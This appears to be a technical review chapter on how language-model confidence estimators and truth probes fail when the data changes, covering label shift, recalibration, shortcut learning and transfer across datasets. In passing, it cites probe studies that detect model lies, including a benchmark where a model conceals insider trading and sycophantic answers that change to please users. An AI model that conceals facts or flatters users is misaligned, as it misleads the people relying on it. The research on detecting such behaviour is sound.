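The estimator outputs 64% and 94% in both settings. These are the true shares of correct answers in the training data, so the training worked perfectly, and a larger training set with the same base rate would not change them. With a base rate of 90%, the evidence has to favour error by more than nine to one before the output drops below 50%. On the new questions, an answer with nine-to-one evidence of error still gets an output of 50%, but has only a 7% chance of being right.

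Statisticians call this kind of change label shift. The base rate changes, but the typical features of right and wrong answers stay the same. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) gives the example of a program that diagnoses a disease from symptoms and is then used in a place where the disease is more common.

If both base rates are known, correcting the output is easy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the formula in log-odds:

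new log-odds = old log-odds + ln(new base rate / old base rate) − ln((1 − new base rate) / (1 − old base rate)).

For a change from 90% to 40%, this subtracts 2.60 from the log-odds of every answer, which divides the odds by 13.5. In the guide's example, the rate rises instead. A filter for unsafe text is trained when 20% of the text is unsafe, and the share later rises to 35%, so an output of 0.5 should become 0.68. An estimator trained on hard questions and used on easy ones would likewise be underconfident. People also tend to be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones, which *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the "hard-easy" effect.

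### The ranking survives

Label shift divides the odds that each answer is right by the same number, so the answers stay in the same order. AUROC doesn't change, because it depends only on how the features are distributed among right answers and among wrong answers. In the hesitation example, AUROC is 0.70 in both settings, but ECE rises from zero to 0.44.

A developer who checks only AUROC on new questions therefore can't tell whether the probabilities are still usable, as Afrin and Shihab (2026) point out in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*.

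Overconfidence causes harm when a program acts on the estimator's outputs. If the program shows only answers rated 94%, then 50 of the 860 answers it shows on the training questions are wrong, or about 6%. On the new questions, 300 of the 660 it shows are wrong, or 45%. The threshold still stops half of the wrong answers, but the model gives six times as many wrong answers on the new questions.

### Correcting the estimates with a few labels

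Under label shift, a developer needs only the new base rate to correct the estimator's outputs. A developer who grades 50 randomly chosen answers can estimate that rate with a typical error of about seven percentage points. If the estimate were 33% or 47% instead of 40%, the corrected output for a hesitant answer would be 9% or 15% instead of 12%, which is still much closer than the uncorrected 64%.

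This is sometimes possible without labels. In the hesitation example, 34% of the new answers contain a hesitation. Since 10% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones do, the base rate of right answers must be 40%. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration* uses a more general version of this reasoning. *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (2024) instead trains a model to recognise the kind of question from a few ungraded examples, such as several questions about abstract algebra, and to adjust the language model's confidence accordingly.

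These corrections don't fix other faults in the estimator. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that an error in the original log-odds stays the same size after the adjustment.

Temperature scaling on the old data doesn't help, because the estimator is already well calibrated there. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) has a clear example from outside language. The researchers trained linear probes on images of blood cells and tested them on images from other sources. ECE was 0.004 on the original source and 0.348 on the new ones. A temperature fitted on the original source reduced the error only to 0.315. Fitting the temperature on labelled images from the new source worked much better:

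| Labelled images from the new source | ECE on the remaining images |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.165 |
| 8 | 0.124 |
| 16 | 0.100 |
| 64 | 0.081 |

Most of the improvement came from the first 16 labels, but even a temperature fitted on all the labels left an ECE of 0.074, possibly because temperature scaling moves every output towards or away from 50% but never across it. It could not turn 64% into 12% in the hesitation example, for instance. Platt scaling could make this correction exactly, because it multiplies the log-odds by one constant and adds another.

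Afrin and Shihab tested such corrections on language models. They asked models to state the probability that another model's answer was right, on eight tasks that ranged from school mathematics to summarisation and programming. With eight small open models as judges, the uncorrected probabilities had an average Brier score of 0.414, which is worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by always saying 50%. Temperature scaling with 16 labels from the new task did damage 9% of the time, compared with 34% for Platt scaling fitted on a different task. The study had only 40 questions per task, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the results support using a few labels from the new task over a larger number from a different one.

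### When the evidence changes its meaning

A base-rate correction assumes that a hesitation is still five times as common among wrong answers as among right ones. Suppose that on the new questions 30% of right answers and 30% of wrong answers contain a hesitation. The correction would still give an answer a 12% chance of being right with a hesitation and 55% without, although the true figure is 40% for both. With enough labels, a developer could adjust the estimator to output 40% for every answer. This would restore calibration, but the estimator could no longer help anyone choose between answers. *Shift Happens* (2021) lists this kind of change, called concept shift, separately from a change in the base rate. On new tasks, estimators often lose some of their ability to rank answers, and adjusting the base rate cannot restore it.

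The accuracy on a new task isn't enough to tell whether an estimator is still calibrated there. Suppose an estimator rates half the answers at 25% and half at 75%, and is perfectly calibrated on its old task. On one new task, 25% of the low-rated answers and 75% of the high-rated ones are right, so the calibration error is still zero. On another, those shares are reversed, and the calibration error is 0.5. The overall accuracy is 50% on all three tasks, so a base-rate correction would change nothing. Afrin and Shihab prove that such pairs of new tasks exist. In their experiments, the difference in accuracy between two tasks correlated only weakly with the failure of a correction (0.25, with a margin of error that included zero). On answers from a second model, the correlation was 0.09.

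They also prove that no method can guarantee calibration from unlabelled data without further assumptions. Two tasks could have questions, answers and scores that look identical, even though 25% of the answers are right on one task and 75% on the other. An estimator would have to give the same outputs on both. If it output 50% for every answer, it would be off by 25 points on each task, and any other constant would increase the error on one of them.

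Real estimators use more than one feature. A probe that reads hidden states may detect signs that a question is hard and lower its output without being given the new base rate. But it can learn what those signs mean only from training examples that were hard for the language model, and an easy dataset contains few of them.

### Making a model uncertain on purpose

Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, expect this shortage to get worse. Public test questions may have been in language models' training data, and the models now answer many of the older sets almost perfectly. A probe trained on such data gets almost only examples of confident, correct answers. If every answer is right, the probe can minimise its loss by outputting nearly 100% for everything. Writing harder questions is expensive and helps only for a while. GPQA, a set of multiple-choice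 science questions written by experts, cost around $120,000. On Humanity's Last Exam, another expert-level test, the accuracy of leading models rose from below 10% to over 60% within a year of its release.

Their solution is to keep the easy questions but make the model worse at answering them. They collected 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the science set SciQ and from CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge. To make sure the questions were easy, they kept only those that a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, had answered correctly. The three models in the main experiments, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Phi-4 (14 billion parameters), all got more than 90% right. They then trained the probes in three steps:

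1. Make a modified copy of the language model that is less certain of its answers.
2. Have the copy answer the easy questions, grade its answers, and train a linear probe on its hidden states.
3. Attach the finished probe to the original language model, whose answers stay as good as before.

The researchers modified the models with dropout and unlearning. Dropout randomly sets some of the numbers in the attention layers to zero, which adds noise to the model's computation. Unlearning reverses ordinary training by changing the weights so that the model becomes less likely to produce the correct answers to 11,679 SciQ training questions. The researchers didn't apply unlearning to CommonsenseQA, so the modified model should still answer those questions confidently, which gives the probe examples of both confident and less confident answers.

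The copy mustn't differ too much from the original, because the probe has to work on the original's hidden states. But a copy that differs too little makes hardly any mistakes. The method assumes that no hard questions are available for choosing the amount of dropout or unlearning, so Hager and colleagues chose the setting that made the probe's outputs vary most on 500 easy questions. A wide range of outputs suggests that the probe has learned to distinguish degrees of uncertainty, whereas a probe that gives nearly everything 99% has learned little about it. The researchers checked this rule on 100 GPQA questions that they hadn't used to choose the setting. For Llama, settings with more variation clearly tended to have better Brier scores.

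The main tests used 198 GPQA questions and the science and mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro. The table shows the results for probes that read the hidden state after the answer. Each cell gives the figure for an ordinary probe, then for unlearning, then for dropout:

| Model and dataset | Model's accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GPQA | 25% | 0.551, 0.306, 0.179 | 0.685, 0.532, 0.624 |
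| Gemma 3 12B, GPQA | 32% | 0.610, 0.324, 0.533 | 0.486, 0.417, 0.529 |
| Phi-4, GPQA | 55% | 0.399, 0.294, 0.237 | 0.591, 0.582, 0.574 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Pro | 37% | 0.455, 0.212, 0.100 | 0.741, 0.631, 0.708 |
| Gemma 3 12B, MMLU-Pro | 53% | 0.406, 0.176, 0.274 | 0.732, 0.676, 0.694 |
| Phi-4, MMLU-Pro | 68% | 0.261, 0.144, 0.086 | 0.683, 0.719, 0.655 |

Dropout and unlearning both improved calibration in all six cases, but each lowered AUROC in five of them. Across all 12 comparisons, which include probes that read the hidden state before the answer, dropout improved the Brier score in 11 and unlearning in 10.

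This is roughly what the base-rate argument predicts. The modified copy gets more of the training questions wrong, so the probe learns from a lower base rate and its outputs fall. That alone would improve calibration on hard questions without improving the ranking. But how the model is made worse also matters. When Hager and colleagues applied dropout to later parts of Llama's layers instead of the attention layers, the probe that predicts before the answer had a Brier score of 0.550 on GPQA instead of 0.267. They also trained probes to recognise ambiguous questions, using an existing dataset, but this improved the Brier score in only 8 of 12 cases and often worsened the ranking. On Llama's GPQA answers, AUROC fell from 0.685 to 0.435.

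The corrected probes are still not very good. Hager and colleagues trained probes with dropout or unlearning for six pairs of model and dataset. The best of these probes has a Brier score below 0.25, the score for always predicting 50%, for only three of the pairs. An estimator that always outputs the model's true accuracy on the dataset would beat the best probe for four of them. Finding that accuracy requires some graded answers, which artificial uncertainty is meant to avoid, but the sampling error calculated above suggests that 50 might be enough. Artificial uncertainty therefore makes most sense when even 50 graded answers to hard questions are unavailable.

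Dropout can also worsen calibration on easy questions. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions that the three models answered with 93% to 98% accuracy, it raised ECE in five of six cases. For Phi-4's probe after the answer, ECE rose from 0.008 to 0.181. When 98% of answers are right, an error that large has to come almost entirely from underconfidence, the opposite of the original problem. Unlearning usually did less damage and sometimes improved calibration. (The paper lists identical results for Phi-4's two unlearning probes, which may be a copying error.) A developer who expects mostly easy questions might therefore prefer unlearning, even though it takes more computation.

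Hager and colleagues also suggest that the problem grows with model size. On MMLU-Pro questions that the three models all got right or all got wrong, the ordinary probes had worse Brier scores for the larger models. With only three models, each from a different developer, this comparison can't separate the effect of size from other differences.

### Thresholds from another dataset

A program that only accepts or rejects answers doesn't need calibrated probabilities, but a threshold chosen on one dataset may not work on another.

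Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, tested this for 19 methods on Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini. They used 500 graded answers to find thresholds that would flag a chosen share of the wrong answers, such as 80%, and then measured the share flagged among 1,000 other answers. The average recall error is the difference between the two shares, averaged over all targets from 0 to 100%. The table shows it for Llama, first with a threshold from the same dataset and then with one from the other dataset:

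| Method | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA (learned) | 0.046 → 0.142 | 0.022 → 0.115 |
| LARS (learned, reads text and token probabilities) | 0.035 → 0.130 | 0.022 → 0.171 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 → 0.073 | 0.020 → 0.068 |
| P(True) | 0.035 → 0.255 | 0.022 → 0.260 |
| EigenScore | 0.040 → 0.295 | 0.022 → 0.275 |

The two learned estimators had trained on questions from both TriviaQA and GSM8K, and only the source of the threshold changed. On GPT-4o-mini's answers to GSM8K, the error for LARS rose from 0.025 to 0.395, so a threshold meant to catch half the wrong answers might catch nearly all of them or very few. Only four of the 19 methods kept the error below 0.10 in every test, and none of the four was trained on graded answers.

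A changed base rate can't explain these failures. The share of wrong answers that a threshold catches depends only on the scores of wrong answers, which label shift doesn't change. In the hesitation example, the threshold caught half the wrong answers in both settings. The scores of wrong answers must therefore differ between trivia and mathematics, which makes a simple base-rate correction less reliable when the task changes. The problem was smaller between similar datasets. When the threshold came from Natural Questions, a dataset of questions people typed into Google, the error on TriviaQA was only 0.029 for SAPLMA but 0.117 for LARS.

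The mix of easy and hard questions also matters when limiting errors among accepted answers. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set thresholds with a statistical method that guarantees a limit on the error rate, provided that new questions resemble those used to set the thresholds. When they changed the mix of question groups, the standard version exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials. Using separate thresholds for groups of different difficulty fixed this for two models on ARC-Challenge, a harder companion to ARC-Easy, but the share of questions answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. Their uncertainty score was not learned, but a learned estimator with one threshold would face the same problem.

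Thresholds sometimes transfer between datasets. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) set them on LongFact, a benchmark for long factual answers, and tested them on FactScore, a set of biographies. Error rates roughly matched the targets, especially the stricter ones. Both datasets involve checking claims in long factual texts, so the change was fairly mild.

### Fine-tuning on familiar questions

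Easy training data can also make the language model itself overconfident, and this error carries over to any estimator that uses the model's probabilities as input. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) divided training questions into "known" and "unknown", according to whether the model could answer them before fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on six equal-sized mixtures of known and unknown questions from OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions.

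Calibration got worse as the share of known questions in the training data rose, both on new OpenBookQA questions and on two other datasets. When the model trained only on known questions, its accuracy stopped improving after about 200 steps but its confidence kept rising. On unknown questions, confidence and accuracy rose together. The training loss helps to explain the difference. If a model already gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, raising that to 0.99 reduces the loss from 0.105 to 0.010. Training on known questions can therefore keep reducing the loss by raising confidence, even after accuracy has stopped improving.

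Removing the known questions isn't a reliable remedy. Leaving out a quarter of them improved calibration on ARC-Challenge but made it worse on OpenBookQA. Wang and colleagues instead keep all the questions and penalize high confidence only on those the model already knows, which they identify by low loss during training. One form of the penalty reduced ECE on OpenBookQA from 0.112 to 0.025. On psychology questions from MMLU, the same model's ECE fell from 0.234 to 0.148, so much of the overconfidence remained. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) pursues the same aim with a different training method. Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on ARC-Easy with this method had calibration error on three other datasets that was on average 31% lower than with the next best method.

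Temperature scaling was a poor substitute in these experiments. A temperature fitted on OpenBookQA reduced ECE on ARC-Challenge only from 0.180 to 0.159. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the model and fitted a temperature on medical questions that the model had to answer in its own words. That temperature raised ECE on OpenBookQA, which is multiple choice, from 0.080 to 0.548. The change of answer format probably made the result worse, but the same temperature also raised ECE on all five other datasets they tried.

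## Does an estimator recognise errors, or features of its training datasets?

A lower base rate makes an estimator's probabilities inaccurate but doesn't change how well it ranks answers. On a new dataset, the ranking often gets worse too. One reason is that an estimator can learn any feature that correlates with the grades in its training data. If most wrong answers in that data come from one kind of prompt, the estimator can score well by recognising the prompt, even if it can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut, or a spurious correlation. A held-out test from the same dataset won't expose a shortcut, because the feature predicts the grades there as well.

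### A rule that looks only at the task

The clearest example comes from RAGTruth, the dataset of texts that models wrote from supplied documents. It covers three tasks: answering everyday questions, summarising news articles, and describing a business from a structured record of details such as its address and opening hours. Dubanowska and colleagues noticed that the business descriptions contain hallucinations far more often than the other texts for all seven models they checked, so they tried a rule that flags every business description and nothing else.

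On responses by Llama 2 7B, this rule had an AUROC of 0.712, compared with 0.704 for SAPLMA and 0.714 for semantic entropy probes. ReDeEP, the leading detector at the time, had 0.733 in one version and 0.746 in another. It measures how much the model attends to the supplied text and how strongly the model's stored knowledge changes its predictions. On responses by Llama 2 13B, the rule reached 0.809 and the better version of ReDeEP reached 0.824.

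The table shows why the rule does so well. The counts are for Llama 2 7B's test responses and were calculated from the published precision of detectors that flagged every response. The last two columns give AUROC for the first version of ReDeEP and for a logistic regression on hidden states.

| Task | With a hallucination | Without | ReDeEP | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business descriptions | 123 | 27 | 0.395 | 0.656 |
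| Questions | 52 | 98 | 0.636 | 0.690 |
| Summaries | 51 | 99 | 0.577 | 0.638 |
| All three | 226 | 224 | 0.732 | 0.795 |

The rule flags 123 of the 226 responses with a hallucination (54%) and 27 of the 224 without one (12%). For a yes-or-no rule, AUROC is one half plus half the difference between these shares, which gives 0.71.

ReDeEP does worse than guessing on business descriptions, and its overall score is higher than its score on any single task. The overall score can be higher because only 27% of the pairs that AUROC compares come from the same task. Based on the figures in the table, ReDeEP ranks about 55% of same-task pairs correctly and about 80% of pairs from different tasks. The simple rule, which uses only the task, gets 50% and 79%. Nearly all of ReDeEP's apparent skill therefore comes from pairs from different tasks, where knowing the task is enough to do almost as well.

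A probe on hidden states could use the same shortcut. Dubanowska and colleagues trained one to recognise the business descriptions, whose prompts contain data in a distinctive format, and it had an AUROC of 1.0. A probe trained to find hallucinations has access to the same information. It doesn't rely entirely on that information, since the logistic regression still scores 0.64 to 0.69 within each task, but these scores are much lower than 0.795.

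The same caution applies to other scores computed on the whole dataset. Rathmayr and colleagues tested their observer probe on responses from all three tasks and six generators. On business descriptions, GPT-4 hallucinated in 28% of responses and Llama 2 13B in 95%, so part of the probe's high AUROC may come from recognising the task or the generator.

### From RAGTruth to SQuAD

If a detector has learned what unsupported text looks like, it should also work on SQuAD, where a model answers questions from a Wikipedia passage. Dubanowska and colleagues trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on Llama 2 7B's answers to SQuAD. Logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.51, SAPLMA 0.55 and ReDeEP 0.52. A logistic regression trained on SQuAD had an AUROC of 0.69, so the hidden states contained a usable signal for that dataset.

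The collapse may be a little less complete than these numbers suggest. People graded RAGTruth by marking any unsupported passage, whereas Llama 3 70B graded the SQuAD answers against a reference, so the meaning of the labels changed along with the texts. The logistic regression's AUROC also almost always equals the recall averaged over the two classes, which happens if AUROC is calculated from yes-or-no predictions instead of scores. A probe that predicts the same class for nearly every new answer then gets about 0.5, however well its scores rank the answers. But SAPLMA's results don't have this pattern, and 0.55 is still close to guessing.

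ReDeEP has few settings to learn, but even these did not transfer from RAGTruth to Dolly, another dataset of answers based on documents. Its AUROC for Llama 3 8B on Dolly was 0.62 with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.50 with settings tuned on RAGTruth.

### Negated sentences

An estimator can learn shortcuts even from a single task. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2024) tested SAPLMA on negated statements. A probe that has learned from sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" should rate "Paris is not the capital of France" as false. Dubanowska and colleagues describe SAPLMA's accuracy on such sentences as random. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) puts the loss of accuracy at roughly 20%. The two accounts agree only if accuracy was about 70% before the drop.

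The likely explanation is that the probe had learned something like "true and contains no negation". On training statements without negations, this gives exactly the same labels as "true", so no amount of such data would favour one over the other. Marks and Tegmark found in 2024 that adding negated statements to the training set helps, although Azizian and colleagues note that their probes still did less well on unfamiliar data.

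### What a near-perfect score can mean

This makes some very high scores hard to interpret. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) trained linear probes on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, compressed to fit on a small graphics card. The probes had an AUROC of 0.997 to 0.998 on HaluEval and 0.998 to 1.000 on a synthetic set of true and false statements about capitals, chemical symbols, authors and planets. On TruthfulQA, their scores were above 0.90.

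All these tests used true and false answers that the model read but hadn't generated. Lee and colleagues had found that a direction learned from such examples can be no better than guessing on a model's own answers.

Another problem with HaluEval is that language models wrote its false answers. If these differ from the true ones in style or length, a probe can separate the two without checking either against the supplied passage. Aiersilan also found a result that suggests this may happen. The entropy of the attention weights in the first layer reached an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.94 on HaluEval, although by that layer the model has done little to relate the answer to the passage. Aiersilan proposes that attention concentrates on the relevant words when the passage supports the answer, but a superficial difference, such as the kind of token that ends the answer, could produce the same result.

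Repeated statements may be a simpler explanation for the perfect scores on the synthetic set. Its four lists contain 78 facts, each yielding one true and one false statement, for a total of 156, but the experiments used 400. Many statements must therefore appear more than once, perhaps in slightly different forms, and a random split would put copies in both the training and the test data. A probe could then score well by memorising capital cities. Aiersilan also reports results from the best layer for each dataset, apparently chosen by its score on about 80 test items, which raises every figure slightly.

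Methods based on sampling scored close to 0.5 in this study because of its design. They measure how much a model's own answers to a prompt vary, so they give the true and the false answer to the same question practically the same score. Aiersilan recognises this and does not conclude that sampling is useless.

The probes show that hidden states separate these particular pairs of texts along a single direction, even in a heavily compressed model. Testing whether that direction is related to error requires a second dataset, which Aiersilan names as the next step.

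### Which datasets share a signal

Azizian and colleagues ran that kind of test on seven datasets. Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B generated their own answers, and a language model graded them against references. The researchers then trained a linear probe on each dataset and tested it on all the others.

Most pairs transferred badly, but probes for TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, which all test general factual knowledge, worked on one another's datasets. Probes for biology questions and for mathematics did not carry over to other subjects. In plots of the hidden states, most tasks formed their own clusters, and the difference between right and wrong answers was small by comparison.

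Would a more varied training set help? Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six datasets and tested it on the seventh. It did substantially worse than a probe trained on the seventh, whichever dataset they left out. They tried two further remedies:

- They looked for the best weighted sum of the six existing probes, using labels from the seventh dataset to choose the weights. This was still worse than a new probe, so the six directions together did not contain the one they needed.
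- They replaced the linear probe with 16 small neural networks and a component that chooses between them. This did no better than the linear probe trained on the same six datasets, even when they tuned its settings on the test task.

A single linear probe trained on all seven datasets performed nearly as well as the specialised probes. The gap therefore comes mostly from leaving a dataset out of training, since one probe can handle several tasks if it is trained on examples of each.

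### How different are the directions?

Azizian and colleagues explain these failures geometrically. The weights of a linear probe define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the cosine of the angle between two directions measures their similarity. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For most pairs of datasets, the probes' directions had a cosine below 0.5, which they call near-orthogonal. The cosine was above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, between which probes transferred well.

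"Orthogonal" is a strong word for this. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and random directions in 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.02, so a pair with a cosine of 0.3 would share a good deal. The cosine also accounted for only about a third of the variation in how much AUROC a probe lost on another dataset.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found a better measure. Hidden states vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along most others, and a difference between two probes matters only where the hidden states vary. They therefore weight the comparison by the covariance matrix Σ of the test data:

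similarity of *a* and *b* = *a*ᵀΣ*b* / √(*a*ᵀΣ*a* · *b*ᵀΣ*b*).

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test examples. Suppose a hidden state has just two numbers, and the first varies ten times as much as the second. One probe adds the numbers and the other subtracts the second from the first. The ordinary cosine between their directions is zero, but their scores have a correlation of 0.98, so in practice they are the same probe.

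In tests on Llama 3.3 70B, the weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in AUROC between datasets, and the ordinary cosine explained 56%. The 98% is less surprising given that the calculation requires a probe trained on the new dataset. Those probes were nearly perfect on that dataset, so agreement with one is almost the same as agreement with the labels. The measure can explain a failed transfer afterwards, but it cannot predict one without labels from the new dataset.

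Small cosines between probes are poor evidence that the probes respond to different things. The stronger evidence from Azizian and colleagues is the loss of AUROC they measured, especially when they left one dataset out.

### Probes that transfer, and one that reverses

Ying and colleagues report much better transfer than the other studies. They built sets of true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical judgements. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. Some of these probes also detected lies in earlier benchmarks, such as one where a model conceals insider trading.

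The exceptions were two datasets on which probes trained on ordinary statements had an AUROC of only about 0.55. The first contains sycophantic answers, where the model replaces its original answer to a science question with the one the user prefers. In the second, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. True statements then go against what the user expects, so Ying and colleagues count them as lies.

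In the opposite direction, a probe trained on the pretending dataset had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements. This is well below the 0.5 expected by chance, so the probe ranked most pairs of true and false statements the wrong way round. It had learned a partly inverted version of truth because the "lies" in its training data were true statements. This is worse than chance performance, because a program that relied on the probe would tend to choose false statements over true ones.

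Further training of the language model seems to make sycophantic answers even harder to detect. Probes trained on ordinary statements detected them with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of Llama 70B and 0.62 in the chat version.

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets together, it did well on each, about as well as the best single probe. They conclude that general truth directions exist, and that poor transfer between two datasets doesn't disprove this. To support the claim, they trained a probe on all the domains, removed its direction from the hidden states, and trained again on what was left. The first five directions they found this way were each accurate across all domains. After removing four of them, they could still find directions that were accurate in one domain and near chance elsewhere.

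The hidden states contain both general and local directions, which helps to explain why transfer is so erratic. A probe trained on one dataset can reduce its loss with either kind or a mixture, and nothing in the training data favours the general one.

This result need not contradict that of Azizian and colleagues, because the tests differed. The probe that worked everywhere had trained on examples from every domain in the test, whereas the experiment with six datasets tested on a seventh that was new to the probe. Both studies found that one probe can cover the tasks in its training data, but neither found one that works reliably on a very different task. The studies are also hard to compare closely because Ying and colleagues used a much larger model, and mostly statements that another model had written. Recognising that a statement is false is easier when the model has learned the relevant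 fact, and hallucinations often occur because it hasn't.

### Low calibration error with a useless ranking

A developer who checks only calibration may not notice that an estimator has failed to transfer to a new dataset. In *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, Ha and Vo (2025) trained random forests, which average the outputs of many decision trees, on hidden states from a middle layer. The table gives their results for Llama 2 7B on three multiple-choice datasets: MMLU (exam questions), RACE (reading comprehension) and SWAG (everyday situations).

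| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | SWAG | 0.776 | 0.125 |
| RACE | RACE | 0.746 | 0.081 |
| MMLU | MMLU | 0.718 | 0.048 |
| MMLU | RACE | 0.671 | 0.094 |
| RACE | MMLU | 0.663 | 0.076 |
| SWAG | MMLU | 0.547 | 0.016 |
| MMLU | SWAG | 0.547 | 0.013 |
| RACE | SWAG | 0.534 | 0.022 |
| SWAG | RACE | 0.520 | 0.014 |

The four estimators with the worst ranking have the lowest calibration error. An estimator that gives every answer the base rate is the extreme case, and these four come close to it. How close can be worked out. Suppose a perfectly calibrated estimator rates one answer *a* and another, lower, *b*. The chance that the first is right and the second wrong is *a*(1 − *b*), and the chance of the reverse is *b*(1 − *a*). The first chance is larger by *a* − *b*. Averaging over all pairs of answers gives

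AUROC = ½ + *D* / (4*p*(1 − *p*)),

where *D* is the average difference between the ratings of two random answers and *p* is the share of right answers. If half the answers are right, an AUROC of 0.520 means that two ratings differ by only two percentage points on average. The estimator trained on SWAG therefore gave nearly every RACE answer about the same rating, and that rating happened to match the share of right answers.

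The formula may also explain why the useful estimators look worse. With an AUROC of 0.776 and half the answers right, calibrated ratings would have to differ from one another by 28 points on average. Random forests average over many trees, which tends to pull their ratings toward the middle, so these ratings were probably not spread out enough.

How well an estimator transfers to another dataset also depends on the language model. With Mistral 7B, the estimator trained on SWAG had an AUROC of 0.640 on RACE, compared with 0.520 for Llama 2. Estimators transferred better between factual questions and reading comprehension than from either to commonsense tasks. Training on two datasets instead of one made little difference. For Llama 2, training on both MMLU and RACE gave an AUROC of 0.548 on SWAG, compared with 0.547 for MMLU alone.

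### Adding simpler inputs

Changing an estimator's inputs sometimes works better than adding training datasets. Many of the thousands of numbers in a hidden state reflect the text's topic and format, whereas a token's probability means much the same thing in any task. Ha and Vo therefore gave their random forests four or five extra inputs, such as the average token probability and the entropy.

Adding the five extra inputs to the hidden states raised AUROC in 32 of 36 transfers. For Llama 2, an estimator trained on SQuAD improved from 0.669 to 0.782 on TriviaQA, close to the 0.796 of one trained on TriviaQA. The four exceptions all involved Llama 2 and SWAG. Ha and Vo measured how much each input contributed to the ratings and found that the estimator for this pair gave the extra inputs relatively little weight, which can easily happen when a forest also has over 4,000 hidden-state numbers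 as inputs.

The large gain on TriviaQA calls for some caution, because Ha and Vo graded short answers by word overlap. Word overlap depends on answer length, and several of the extra inputs may too. An estimator can appear to transfer well between two datasets only because both have the same grading fault. The gains were much smaller on multiple-choice questions, which don't have this problem.

### Compressing the hidden states

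*From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 kinds of input under equal conditions, using seven datasets in three formats (short answer, yes-or-no and multiple choice). The table gives the average AUROC of linear probes for Qwen3-8B, first on other datasets in the training format, then on datasets in a different format.

| Input | Same format | Different format |
|---|---|---|
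| Share of attention paid to the prompt | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Hidden state, averaged over tokens | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Internal variance | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Ten highest token probabilities | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Entropy | 0.39 | 0.42 |

Internal variance, a compact summary of how widely the hidden states spread, transferred best of the inputs, with almost no loss in performance when the format changed. On familiar data it was only middling, with an AUROC of 0.76 averaged over five models, compared with 0.83 for the averaged hidden state. A researcher who chose inputs by their scores on familiar data would therefore have passed it over.

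Compression may help because a probe with fewer inputs has fewer ways to recognise a dataset. The tests of probe design support this, since larger neural networks generally transferred worse than linear probes on the same inputs. The attention measure may fail across formats because it depends on how much text the model has written, and a one-word verdict provides very little.

But a small number of inputs isn't enough, as the last row of the table shows. A linear probe that receives only one number can learn only a threshold and which side of it is better. If high entropy goes with wrong answers in the training dataset but with right answers in another, the probe ranks the second dataset backwards. Entropy also ranked answers backwards in one of the Truth Anchoring tests. A single-number probe trained on a different dataset sometimes beat one trained on the matching dataset. Srey and colleagues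 attribute this to the unstable direction of the relationship and warn against reading it as an improvement.

The advantage of internal variance isn't settled either. It belongs to a family of measures that the group itself proposed, and the ranking of the inputs changed substantially on Gemma 3 12B. In both models, the raw hidden states lost much of their lead when the format changed. That conclusion is safer than recommending any particular input.

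In a harder transfer test, Srey and colleagues then trained probes on all seven datasets and applied them to single claims in longer texts about people, books, cities and other subjects. The probes had not been trained on texts of this kind or on labels for single claims. They kept some ability to rank claims, but performed close to chance for several combinations of input and subject. For Qwen3-8B, probes with compressed inputs were among the best methods. For Gemma and Llama 3.1 8B, scores that need no training were often as good or better.

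A probe can do worse even on data close to its training set. For Qwen3-8B, a probe trained on 256 claims from biographies had an AUROC of 0.78 on similar biographies but only 0.65 on a second set. The prompts were almost identical, with "Tell me a bio" in place of "Tell me a paragraph bio". However, a language model graded the first set against reference evidence and the second set without it. The share of correct claims also rose from 33% in the first set to 67% in the second. The drop in AUROC may therefore be partly due to a change in what the grader counted as correct, rather than a failure of the probe.

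### When to expect transfer

An estimator is most likely to work on a new dataset that calls for the same skill as its training data, as when both are collections of general knowledge questions. This is the most consistent finding across these studies. Azizian and colleagues cite a similar result for reasoning models, whose probes worked on similar datasets but failed when the type of reasoning changed. A shared format and a shared grading standard also help. A shared subject is a less reliable sign that an estimator will transfer, as the two sets of biographies illustrate.

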